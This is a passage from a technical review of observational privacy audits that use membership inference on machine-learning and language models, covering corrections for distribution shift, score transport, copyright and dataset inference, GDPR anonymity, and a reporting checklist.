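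| ResNet-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-70m, press-statement titles | about 0.6 | above 0.95 | about 0.6 |

In the DP-SGD case, the uncorrected ROC curve rose above the limit implied by the algorithm's proven privacy guarantee, so leakage alone could not explain it. The corrected curve stayed below the limit.

For ridge regression, the correction removed only about 70% of the inflation. With the true propensities, the corrected AUC was 0.56, so the remaining inflation came from estimating the propensities. Logistic regression has exactly the right form for this simulated shift, but it had to estimate a coefficient for each of 2,500 features. With real data, the right form is also unknown.

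The correction was also less dependable away from the average. At an FPR of 20%, the attack on ridge regression had a TPR of 24% with matched non-members and 20% after correction with the true propensities, which is no better than chance. The corrected TPR also varied about twice as much between simulations as the matched one. TPR estimates at an FPR of 0.1% or 1%, the range that matters most for privacy, would depend on even fewer heavily weighted records.

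The CIFAR-10 experiment used the same proportions as the example above, with clean images making up 90% of the members and 10% of the non-members. Noise raised the loss on most non-members, and the uncorrected attack wrongly counted this higher loss as evidence of non-membership. The paper's appendix gives slightly different values, 0.75 before correction and 0.66 after, but the conclusion is the same. This was a favourable test because the researchers built the overlap into the data and a classifier can easily detect the noise.

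For the press statements, they fine-tuned Pythia-70m on half of the titles published by the Biden White House. The other half served as matched non-members, and titles from the second Trump administration served as shifted non-members. The language of the two administrations differs so much that the uncorrected attack was nearly perfect, with an AUC above 0.95. The correction lowered the AUC to about 0.6, which is impressive, but the result probably depends on a small number of Trump-era titles that resemble Biden-era ones.

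They also applied the correction to Pythia-12b on six parts of the Pile. On arXiv, GitHub and PubMed Central, members and non-members differed strongly, and the correction removed most of the attack's apparent success. They differed less on Hacker News, Wikipedia and general web text, where the correction changed little. This fits the near-chance results that Duan and colleagues found for pretrained models. However, the experiment had no matched reference set, and the samples were small. GitHub had 268 non-members, and a fifth of them, about 54, were available for each evaluation.

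These estimates measure how well one attack works on average over records like the members. Even and colleagues say they aim to measure this average success rather than to bound DP. None of the estimates is a lower bound on ε or μ. Putting a corrected TPR and FPR into the DP inequality would give a number without a valid confidence level, because the error depends on the unknown α, β and propensity errors. Average success may still be more relevant than a DP bound to a regulator who wants to know whether a published attack works on a model.

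### Using saved checkpoints

If the developer published copies of the model from different stages of training, the auditor can compare changes in scores instead of the scores themselves. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) do this in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, using a method from economics, difference-in-differences. Suppose that just before the model trains on a batch of text, its loss is 3.0 on that batch and 2.8 on held-out text. Later, the losses are 2.6 and 2.7. The loss fell by 0.4 on the batch and by 0.1 on the held-out text, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 0.3. Comparing only the later losses would have given 0.1, because the batch was harder to begin with.

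The two sets therefore need not be equally difficult, but they must follow parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not trained on the batch, the batch's average loss would have changed by the same amount as the held-out text's. This assumption is weaker than requiring both sets to come from the same distribution, but it can fail when the distributions differ greatly. For example, if the batch is code and the held-out text is news, a model that is rapidly learning to program will improve more on the code than on the news, even without training on that batch.

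Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, whose developers released the checkpoints and the order of the training data. Larger models memorised more of their training data and retained it longer, and the trends were stable enough across sizes that small models could be used to predict memorisation in large ones. Like weighting, the method estimates an average effect, not a privacy bound. An auditor who has only the final model also cannot use it.

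### Transporting scores from one population to another

Yang and colleagues want a lower bound on μ, so they need a full set of scores to use in place of those of matched non-members. Their method, score transport, estimates how scores depend on features among the shifted non-members, then applies that relationship to the members' features. It does not use the members' scores at this step, because they would already reflect memorisation.

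The central assumption, conditional score invariance, is that non-members with the same features z have the same distribution of scores in both populations. This would hold for the loss if z were the complete record, including its label, because the model gives identical records identical losses. But the auditor has to compress each record into a list of numbers, 768 in these experiments, and the assumption fails if the encoder drops information that affects the loss and differs between the populations.

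The auditor sets aside some members and non-members as reference data and keeps the rest for the audit. The auditor can transport the scores in two ways.

Residual transport fits a regression m(z) that predicts the average non-member score from the features z. Suppose a non-member scores −1.5 and the regression predicts −1.3 for its features, so its residual is −0.2. The auditor draws a random reference member, for which the regression predicts a non-member score of −0.5, and adds the residual to get a transported score of −0.7. This works if the shift changes the typical score but leaves the spread around it unchanged.

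Quantile transport also allows the spread and tails of the scores to change. It estimates the percentile of the non-member's score among non-members with similar features, say the 30th. It then predicts the 30th percentile of non-member scores for the randomly drawn member's features and uses that as the transported score.

In both versions, the auditor repeats the draw 100 times for each non-member, combines the distributions, and takes evenly spaced values from the combined distribution as the new non-member scores. The auditor then uses the f-DP calculation of Mahloujifar and colleagues to compare these with the real scores of the audit members. The proof for that calculation does not cover this use, because the non-member scores are predictions and no coin flip or random sampling decided which records would get them. The accuracy of the result therefore depends on the accuracy of the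 predictions.

### Measuring the extrapolation error

Predictions are least reliable for members that resemble few or none of the non-members. Yang and colleagues estimate the resulting error by setting themselves similar prediction problems with known answers, using only the non-members:

1. Find the direction in feature space that leads from the average non-member to the average member, after rescaling the features to account for their spread and correlation.
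2. Order the reference non-members along this direction.
3. Take a slice of the non-members least like the members and another of those most like them.
4. Fit the transport on the far slice and predict the scores of the near one.
5. Compute one privacy bound from the predicted scores and another from the actual scores. The first minus the second is the extrapolation error.
6. Repeat this for 50 slice sizes, from half of the non-members down to a tenth. Smaller slices are further apart.
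7. Fit a line to the 95th percentile of the errors as a function of distance, and read off its value at the actual distance between non-members and members.

The auditor subtracts this value from the transported bound and reports 0 if the result is negative. If the transported bound on μ is 0.9 and the line gives an error of 0.25, the corrected bound is 0.65. A bootstrap with 200 repetitions allows for sampling error. Fitting the full procedure's 10,100 small networks took one to three hours on a single GPU.

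The subtraction is necessary. Without it, the transported scores sometimes gave bounds above those from matched non-members.

### What score transport recovered

The table gives lower bounds on μ for three of the models that Yang and colleagues audited.

| Members | Shifted non-members | Bound with matched non-members | Corrected bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | the same kind of photographs, strongly brightened (CIFAR-10-C, level 5) | 0.76 | 0.42 (quantile) |
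| DomainNet photographs | DomainNet paintings of the same kinds of objects | 0.49 | 0.31 (residual) |
| arXiv papers, February 2023 | arXiv papers, February 2026 | 1.49 | 1.37 (residual), 1.39 (quantile) |

Without correction, the brightened photographs would have given a bound of 1.51, twice the matched bound. A fourth experiment used non-members from CINIC-10, which are mostly shrunken ImageNet photographs. The bound was 2.00 without correction and 0.59 with quantile transport. The method also corrected an inflated audit of an advertising model when the non-members dated from 23 days after the training data. When the gap was only seven days, the audit needed little correction.

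Yang and colleagues ran both corrections by Cebere and colleagues on the same data. As the shift grew, these gave smaller bounds than score transport, often close to zero. Score transport was therefore more informative on these datasets, while staying below the matched bound. If there is no shift, however, score transport subtracts an error that doesn't exist, and an ordinary one-run calculation is better.

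The methods differ most in how they treat records without close counterparts. A propensity correction provides no estimate for these records, whereas score transport predicts their scores. Those predictions come from assumptions about how scores behave outside the observed range.

This can fail, for example, on the program that ignores its training data and outputs 1 for books from before 2020 and 0 for later ones. Suppose the output is the membership score, the older books are members and the newer ones are non-members. All the non-members score 0, so the transport predicts 0 for older books too. The calibration shows no error, because every slice of the non-members also scores 0. The members all score 1, so the audit reports a high μ even though the program leaks nothing, whereas a propensity correction would report 0.

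Real models are usually smoother than this program, so extrapolation over a moderate distance may be reasonable. In a simulation with a true μ of 0.67, the method gave usable bounds up to a fairly large shift, but it gave no meaningful estimate at the largest shift, where the populations barely overlapped.

### How much the guarantee covers

Yang and colleagues prove that the corrected bound is no higher than the bound from matched non-members with probability at least 0.95 − η, where η is the chance that the fitted line is too low. The proof needs three further conditions:

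- at the same distance, the real extrapolation error is no worse in its upper tail than the errors between slices;
- the error does not shrink as the distance grows;
- the real distance is within the range covered by the slices.

The guarantee is therefore relative to a matched audit, not to the true μ. A matched audit's result can be too high by chance, with a probability of up to 2.5% at the level used in these experiments. Adding the 5% that the theorem allows gives a possible error rate of 7.5%, even if η is 0.

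An auditor can check whether the real distance is within range, but without matched non-members they can't check whether errors between slices of paintings are a fair guide to the error between paintings and photographs. The slices are also nested, with the smallest near slice contained in every larger one, so their errors are closely related. The 50 calibration points therefore provide less information than 50 independent points would, which makes it hard to estimate a 95th percentile from them.

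The experimental evidence is more encouraging. Yang and colleagues had matched non-members, so they could compare the estimated error with the real one, and the estimate was larger in every setting they tested. This included CINIC-10 and DomainNet, where conditional score invariance was violated. Matched non-members there scored higher than the transport predicted, which by itself would make a privacy bound too high, but the subtraction was large enough to compensate. They also discarded the longer-distance slices to test the method beyond the calibrated range. With only the closest half of the slices, the DomainNet bound fell from 0.28 to 0.06, while the others barely changed. Going beyond the range therefore reduced power in these tests but did not make the bounds invalid, though a handful of datasets cannot show that this is generally so.

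Another problem is that Yang and colleagues report the best of several bounds. They compute a bound with each version of transport and report the larger one, and they also try four numbers of guesses and keep the best. In an appendix, they correct for trying four guess counts by dividing the permitted error among them, which lowered the bounds by at most 15.7%. The largest drop was for quantile transport on CINIC-10, from 0.53 to 0.44. (The main text gives 0.59 for the same audit.) The correction does not cover the choice between the two versions of transport.

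Dividing the permitted error by eight instead of four would cover that choice in the f-DP calculation. But each version also has its own extrapolation estimate, which can be too low 5% of the time. To keep the chance that either estimate is too low at 5%, the auditor would have to fit the line to the 97.5th percentile of the errors, which is even harder to do with 50 related points.

Choosing the version in advance is simpler. Residual transport did better on DomainNet, where overlap was poor, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the tails of a distribution from sparse data. An auditor could therefore choose based on overlap before looking at any scores. Reporting the smaller of the two bounds would also avoid the selection problem, but that bound could be much weaker. Yang and colleagues describe their results in terms of "at least one of our two variants",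 and on some datasets the other version was much weaker.

### When whole classes are missing

Score transport assumes that members and non-members include the same classes. Sometimes the non-members lack the class the auditor cares about, for example because the auditor cannot lawfully collect images of child sexual abuse for comparison.

*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* shows that attacks based on shadow models, including LiRA, fail when the shadow models have never seen one of the classes being tested. Such a shadow model gives that class's label a probability of almost zero. Any confidence the audited model shows on that class then looks like evidence of membership, so the attack produces many false positives.

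Quantile-regression attacks handle differences between records better than a single threshold does. The auditor trains one model on non-members to predict the score a record would get if the audited model had not trained on it, then flags the record if its actual score is unusually high compared with that prediction. Suppose an unusual photograph scores 3.0 when the prediction is 2.0, and an easy one scores 5.0 when the prediction is 5.2. With a single threshold, the easy photograph would look like the likelier member, but a quantile-regression attack ranks the unusual one higher because its score is above its prediction.

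This can strengthen ordinary audits too. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (Liu, Boglioni et al., 2025) used such an attack on CIFAR-10 models trained with DP-SGD, where the auditor saw only the final model. With 47,500 training images, the average lower bound on ε from the original one-run theorem rose from 0.16 to 0.21, although the f-DP version fell slightly, from 0.15 to 0.13. Gains were larger in most tests with smaller training sets. Each figure is the highest obtained after trying many different numbers of guesses, so all are probably somewhat inflated.

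For the unseen-class experiments, Thaker and colleagues scored each record by the gap between the model's two strongest predictions, so the attack did not need the true label. They removed each of CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes in turn from the attack's training data. At an FPR of 1%, quantile regression identified 3.8% of members in the missing class on average, and LiRA identified 1.4%. On ImageNet, quantile regression also identified about 3.8% of members in the missing classes, whether 100 or 900 of the 1,000 classes were missing. An attack trained on all the available data identified 9.0% of members overall.

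The attack can transfer because the features that predict a score, such as how cluttered an image is, may be common to many classes. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* shows that the intended FPR carries over from the seen classes to the full population if the ratio between the two populations' densities is a linear function of the features the attack has learned. This again requires overlap, but in the space of learned features, where an unseen class may look much like the others. In a rough check, the condition held best on ImageNet, where the attack did well, and worst on CINIC-10, where it did badly.

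Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the average FPR over the full population. The overall FPR can be 1% while the FPR on an unseen class that makes up 5% of the data is 20%. The experiments avoided this problem by measuring the FPR on real non-members from the missing class, but the auditor in the motivating example has no such non-members.

That limits the attack's use in a privacy bound. A TPR of 3.8% at an FPR of 1% would correspond to an ε of about 1.3, ignoring sampling error and δ. If the FPR on the unseen class were 4%, the same TPR would be no evidence of leakage. An auditor can still compute a valid bound from the classes in both sets, but it would not show whether the model had memorised images from the missing class.

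## Interpreting and reporting the result

An observational audit produces a lower bound on ε or μ. For GPT-2 after 150 epochs of fine-tuning, Cebere and colleagues' lowest corrected bound was μ ≥ 0.67, at an intended confidence of 95%.

### What a positive bound rules out

A guarantee of μ = 0.67 would limit the TPR of any attack to about 5% at a 1% FPR, 0.8% at a 0.1% FPR, and 27% at a 10% FPR.

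A lower bound of 0.67 on μ means that the auditor has rejected every guarantee with μ below 0.67. If the developer had promised μ ≤ 0.5, which limits the TPR to 3%, the promise would be false.

An attacker may be able to exceed the 5%, because the true μ may be much higher. The 5% is not the TPR of the auditor's own attack, which may have exceeded the Gaussian limit at a different FPR.

The rejection also assumes that the audit records are independent, that their labels do not come from the model's output, and that the propensity estimates are at least as far from 0.5 as the true propensities. A developer who disputes the result can challenge any of these assumptions, most directly by building a better propensity classifier. Objecting that the attack was weak would not help, because a weak attack makes the bound too low.

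How much a given μ matters in practice depends on how common members are among the records an attacker cares about. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, judge attacks by their precision, the share of flagged records that really are members:

p · TPR / [p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR],

where p is the share of members among all candidates. With a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 1%, precision is 83% if half of the candidates are members, but only 36% if a tenth are. Jebreel and colleagues call an attack reliable only if its precision is at least 95% when p is 10%, which requires a TPR 171 times the FPR. A bound of μ ≥ 0.67 comes nowhere near showing that such an attack exists.

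Two bounds are comparable only if the auditors used similar attacks and similar records. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's auditing software, reports results from two versions of LiRA on the same image classifier. The full version, which uses shadow models trained both with and without each tested record, gave an "empirical epsilon" of 2.37. A version that takes less computation, because it uses only models trained without the record, gave 1.11.

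Readers should also check what a label such as "empirical epsilon" means. In PrivacyGuard's bootstrap analysis, it is the highest upper end of the 95% confidence intervals across all thresholds. That value is not a lower bound, though it may be a sensible warning level for a developer.

### What a bound of zero can mean

A bound of 0 means the auditor could not reject the claim that the model leaks nothing. Low leakage is only one possible reason.

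| Possible reason | How to check |
| --- | --- |
| Too few records | Calculate the bound that a perfect attack would reach with the same number of guesses |
| Poor overlap | Look at the histogram of propensity scores and the effective sample size |
| Weak attack | Run the same attack on a similar model that is known to memorise |
| Little leakage | No direct check, but more plausible once the other reasons are unlikely |

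A simulation can test for both a shortage of records and poor overlap. The auditor keeps the audit records, labels and propensity scores, but replaces the attack's scores with random draws from a Gaussian with mean 1 for members and mean 0 for non-members, which corresponds to μ = 1. The auditor then runs the whole correction on the simulated scores many times. If most of the resulting bounds are 0, the audit could not have detected even that much leakage, and the real result is uninformative. This would probably happen with Enron emails as members and TREC emails as non-members.

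To test the attack, the auditor can fine-tune a similar public model on some known records for many epochs, so that it almost certainly memorises them. If the attack also fails on this model, it is too weak. If it succeeds, it may still be too weak for the audited model. Cebere and colleagues warn that loss-based attacks may get too little signal when access is heavily restricted, particularly from models trained with DP.

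Even a series of good attacks can leave it unclear how private a model is. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) added a filter to DP-SGD that drops suspicious records during training. The filter's score for a record depends on the other records only through the privately trained model, so the proved upper bound on ε stays the same. The filter caused almost no loss of model accuracy, but with it, a range of audits that planted unusual images and used only the final model gave lower bounds on ε near 0.

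Modi and colleagues offer two explanations. Either the filtered algorithm is more private than anyone can currently prove, or existing audits miss some leakage. The second seems plausible because these audits typically plant a mislabelled or out-of-place image, which the filter is designed to remove. A bound near 0 is therefore weak evidence about the privacy of records that pass the filter.

### Ordinary records and the most exposed ones

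A low bound from randomly chosen records is also weak evidence about the records most at risk. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on a random half of a collection of web text, so members and non-members had the same distribution. With 128 reference models and a single pass over a typical amount of data, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size and was 0.55 for the largest model. Ten passes raised the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.57 to 0.80.

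Individual records differed widely from these averages. Records that the model saw late in training were easier to identify than those it saw early, and the most exposed records tended to be longer. For many others, the attack's accuracy was close to chance, and its guess could change with the random seed that set the order of the training data.

In one model with 140 million parameters, 713 of the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be members were members. If we treat these as 1,000 guesses in a one-run audit, the lower bound on ε is about 0.8 (with δ = 0). The bound would have been smaller if the auditor had had to guess on every record.

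Repetition can increase exposure much more. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, with extra documents inserted. For each of 7,814 matched pairs of documents, they flipped a coin to decide which one to insert. For arXiv papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect on the model's predictions grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. The attack began to identify most members at a 1% FPR between four and eight copies. An audit of documents that each appear once therefore reveals little about how exposed a private letter is if a dozen websites have copied it.

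Auditors can look for exposed records without retraining the model. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, show that in linear regression, two properties of a record determine how well the best attack on its loss can do. One is its leverage h, which measures how unusual its features are. The other is its error e, the distance between its outcome and the true trend. Training on the record lowers its expected squared loss by approximately

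2he² / (n − d),

where n is the number of training records and d the number of features. A record with ten times the usual leverage and three times the usual error therefore has a gap 90 times as large.

For neural networks, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé apply the same idea to the last layer, which is usually linear. Their score needs only one trained model, and it found the records most vulnerable to LiRA better than the loss or the size of the gradient did.

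An observational auditor with access to the model's internals could use this score to choose which records to guess on. The privacy bound would remain valid if the auditor applied the same rule to every audit record without looking at its label, and used separate data to estimate which features are unusual. The score only ranks records and does not bound ε.

### Whether one document was used

An audit starts with records whose membership is known. In a copyright case, the plaintiff may instead need to prove that a developer used a particular document. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) similarly distinguishes internal privacy tests before deployment from membership claims that a model's owner may want to refute.

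Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that membership inference cannot prove a commercial model was trained on a particular document. The plaintiff must show that the attack would rarely flag the document if the model had not been trained on it. Measuring this false positive rate would require training models without the document, which outsiders cannot do. They can measure how often the attack flags other documents, but that rate may be very different.

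For example, suppose that half of the models trained without the document have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while all of them have a loss of 1 on every other unseen document. An attack that flags any loss below 0.5 would never flag the other documents, but it would flag this one for half of the models trained without it, and the developer would be wrongly accused in those cases.

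Comparing the published text with unpublished drafts does not solve the problem, because publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan pages, but not on the books, would still assign the published text a higher probability than the same text with another name.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They conclude that an attack can identify a group of similar records that the model has memorised, but cannot reliably identify which of them the developer used for training. A developer accused in court of training on a particular record could discredit the accusation by showing how often the attack wrongly flags similar non-members.

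A privacy bound from many records can be valid without a false positive rate for each document. With matched non-members, a document on which the model happens to do well was as likely to be on the member list as on the non-member list, and the one-run calculation relies on that randomness.

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) partly answers Zhang and colleagues by adjusting existing attacks to keep the expected rate of false discoveries below a chosen level. However, its CIFAR-10 experiments used shadow models, and outsiders cannot train comparable ones for a large commercial model.

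Banaei and colleagues had almost exactly the comparison that outsiders lack, an official training run with the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents. But for previously unseen documents inserted once, comparing the two models' likelihoods identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% FPR. A refined score raised this to 8.8%, and adding separate thresholds for each type of text raised it to 31.4%. Some documents therefore do leave a clear trace, but no real plaintiff would have such a closely matched reference model.

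The experiment also shows why a higher likelihood alone is poor evidence of membership. For arXiv papers that the researchers never inserted, the average log-likelihood per token was 0.042 higher under their model than under the official one, presumably because they had inserted other arXiv papers. Inserting a paper added only another 0.023 on average.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof:

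- **A random string.** The author hides one in the document before publication. If there were 1,000 equally likely strings and the model ranks the real one among its top ten, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%.
- **A watermark.** The author gives the text a subtle statistical pattern, then tests whether the model has picked it up.
- **Extraction.** The plaintiff gets the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt.

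Natural identifiers such as hashes can serve as random strings without advance planning. But if other pages contain the same hash, a successful test shows only that the hash was somewhere in the training data.

### Whether a whole dataset was used

Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained a model on a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive. It combines membership scores across many documents and compares them with scores for a held-out set from the same source. Differences too small to identify any one document as a member can add up to strong evidence across the collection.

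In the OLMo experiment, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the collection at the 5% significance level. An outsider who retrained the reference model with a different random seed would need 14 pairs. With the public checkpoint from before the training stage as the reference model, the number rises to 87. The conditions were favourable because each member was paired with a non-member of similar length and difficulty from the same source.

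A privacy audit starts with known members and measures how much the model reveals about them, while a test for data use checks whether the developer trained on a collection at all. The two results can therefore look contradictory. Suppose an attack on matched records gets 5,200 of 10,000 guesses right. Random guessing would do this well only about once in 30,000 tries, so the result is strong evidence that the developer used the collection, even though the lower bound on ε is only about 0.05.

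Dataset inference is as sensitive to the held-out set as an audit is to its non-members. Zhao and colleagues found false accusations even after randomly dividing one blogger's posts. They warn that a dishonest author could exploit this sensitivity by supplying held-out texts that differ from the published ones. An honest author has another problem, because a developer can train on unpublished texts once they are disclosed for the test, which may make them useless for testing the next model.

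### When the developer knows the audit records

A developer who knows which non-members the auditor will use can make the model appear to leak less by training on them, or on near-copies. The earlier attack, which is right on 75% of each list, gives a lower bound on ε of 0.98 after 1,000 guesses. If the developer secretly trained on half of the non-members, the attack's measured accuracy falls to 62.5% and the bound to 0.40. If the developer trained on all of them, the bound is probably 0, even though the model leaks as much as before. Near-duplicates that get into the training data by accident can weaken an audit in the same way.

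Records created after training ended avoid this problem, because the developer could not have trained on them. The disadvantage is distribution shift, and correcting for it usually lowers the bound. These records may still be the better choice if the developer has an interest in the result and knows the split in advance.

Using non-members dated after the model's training cutoff only helps if the model has not been updated since. Zhang and colleagues note that official cutoff dates may be inaccurate, and that developers may update a model without changing the date. The auditor should therefore record the exact version of the model, with a hash of its weights if they are available, before collecting the non-members.

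A developer who controls access to the model could also recognise the auditor's queries and alter the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses this problem for fairness audits, which compare a model's decisions across groups of people. In an ordinary black-box audit, the developer can concentrate the changes on the audited records. The paper's protocol forces the developer to change many more outputs to pass reliably, which makes the manipulation easier to detect. A privacy auditor could make targeted changes harder by mixing the audit records with many ordinary queries, or avoid the problem by testing a copy of the model directly.

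### Evidence that a model is anonymous

EU data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to ensure that national authorities apply the law consistently, and its view is that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

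- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

The assessment must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Authorities decide case by case, using the developer's documentation. Relevant evidence includes steps to limit the collection of personal data, make people harder to identify and prevent extraction, as well as tests of resistance to state-of-the-art attacks. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* lists membership inference among the methods to consider.

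An observational audit can help show that a model resists attacks, but it is better suited to challenging a claim of anonymity than to supporting one. To support one, a developer must show that the risk is below some level, whereas the audit gives a lower bound on leakage. A bound of 0 shows only that a particular attack detected no leakage on particular records. An average over many people could also hide a serious risk to a few of them.

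A positive bound shows that the training procedure leaks information about membership, but this leak may not identify anyone or reveal anything new about them. Members that are easy to detect through membership inference can still be hard to extract. Among the 713 members that LiRA ranked highest in the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, even the easiest to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An authority concerned about extraction therefore needs to test for it separately.

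Jebreel and colleagues go further and argue that membership inference is a weak privacy threat under realistic conditions. They require an attack to be affordable, citing the GDPR's reference to means reasonably likely to be used. They also require it to give nearly certain answers about a competitive model that does not overfit. Affordability fits the Opinion well, but near-certainty is harder to reconcile with it because the Opinion explicitly includes probabilistic extraction. They accept, however, that membership alone can be sensitive, for example when everyone in the dataset attended an addiction treatment programme.

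The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July 2026, set out three criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. Whether data are anonymous may also depend on who holds them and what other information the holder can reach. An auditor cannot determine any of this directly from a value of μ, so they would have to explain what an attacker could learn about a person from a successful membership guess.

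### A reporting checklist

The practical guidelines by Cebere and colleagues cover most of what a reader needs to judge an observational audit. With a few additions for attack strength and gaming, a report should include:

1. **Model and access.** Give the exact version of the model and the date on which the auditor fixed it. State whether the auditor saw the weights, the output probabilities or only generated text, and which attack they used.
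2. **Sampling.** Explain how the auditor chose the members and non-members, and how they established each label without using the model. List any records they removed and explain how they treated near-duplicates and records from the same source.
3. **Overlap.** Show a histogram of the propensity scores for each list and give the effective sample size. For an audit of μ, also give the number of records with propensities between 1/3 and 2/3.
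4. **Uncorrected and feature-only results.** Report the bound without correction, clearly marked as invalid if there is a shift, and the success of an attack that sees only the records. These figures show how much of the apparent leakage the shift could explain.
5. **Several propensity models.** Vary the encoder as well as the classifier, and confirm that none of them used the audited model's outputs. Report every result, and use the lowest bound as the headline figure.
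6. **Error budget.** State how the auditor divided the permitted chance of error, for example 2.5% for the privacy test and 2.5% for the bootstrap. Explain how they allowed for trying several attacks, thresholds or numbers of guesses.
7. **Power.** Give the highest bound that a perfect attack could have reached. If the reported bound is 0, include the results of the simulation and of the attack on a model known to memorise.
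8. **Released artefacts.** Publish the propensity models, audit records, code and random seeds so that sceptics can test the correction. If the records are private, give an independent reviewer access instead. Use new non-members for the next audit, since developers can train on any that become public.
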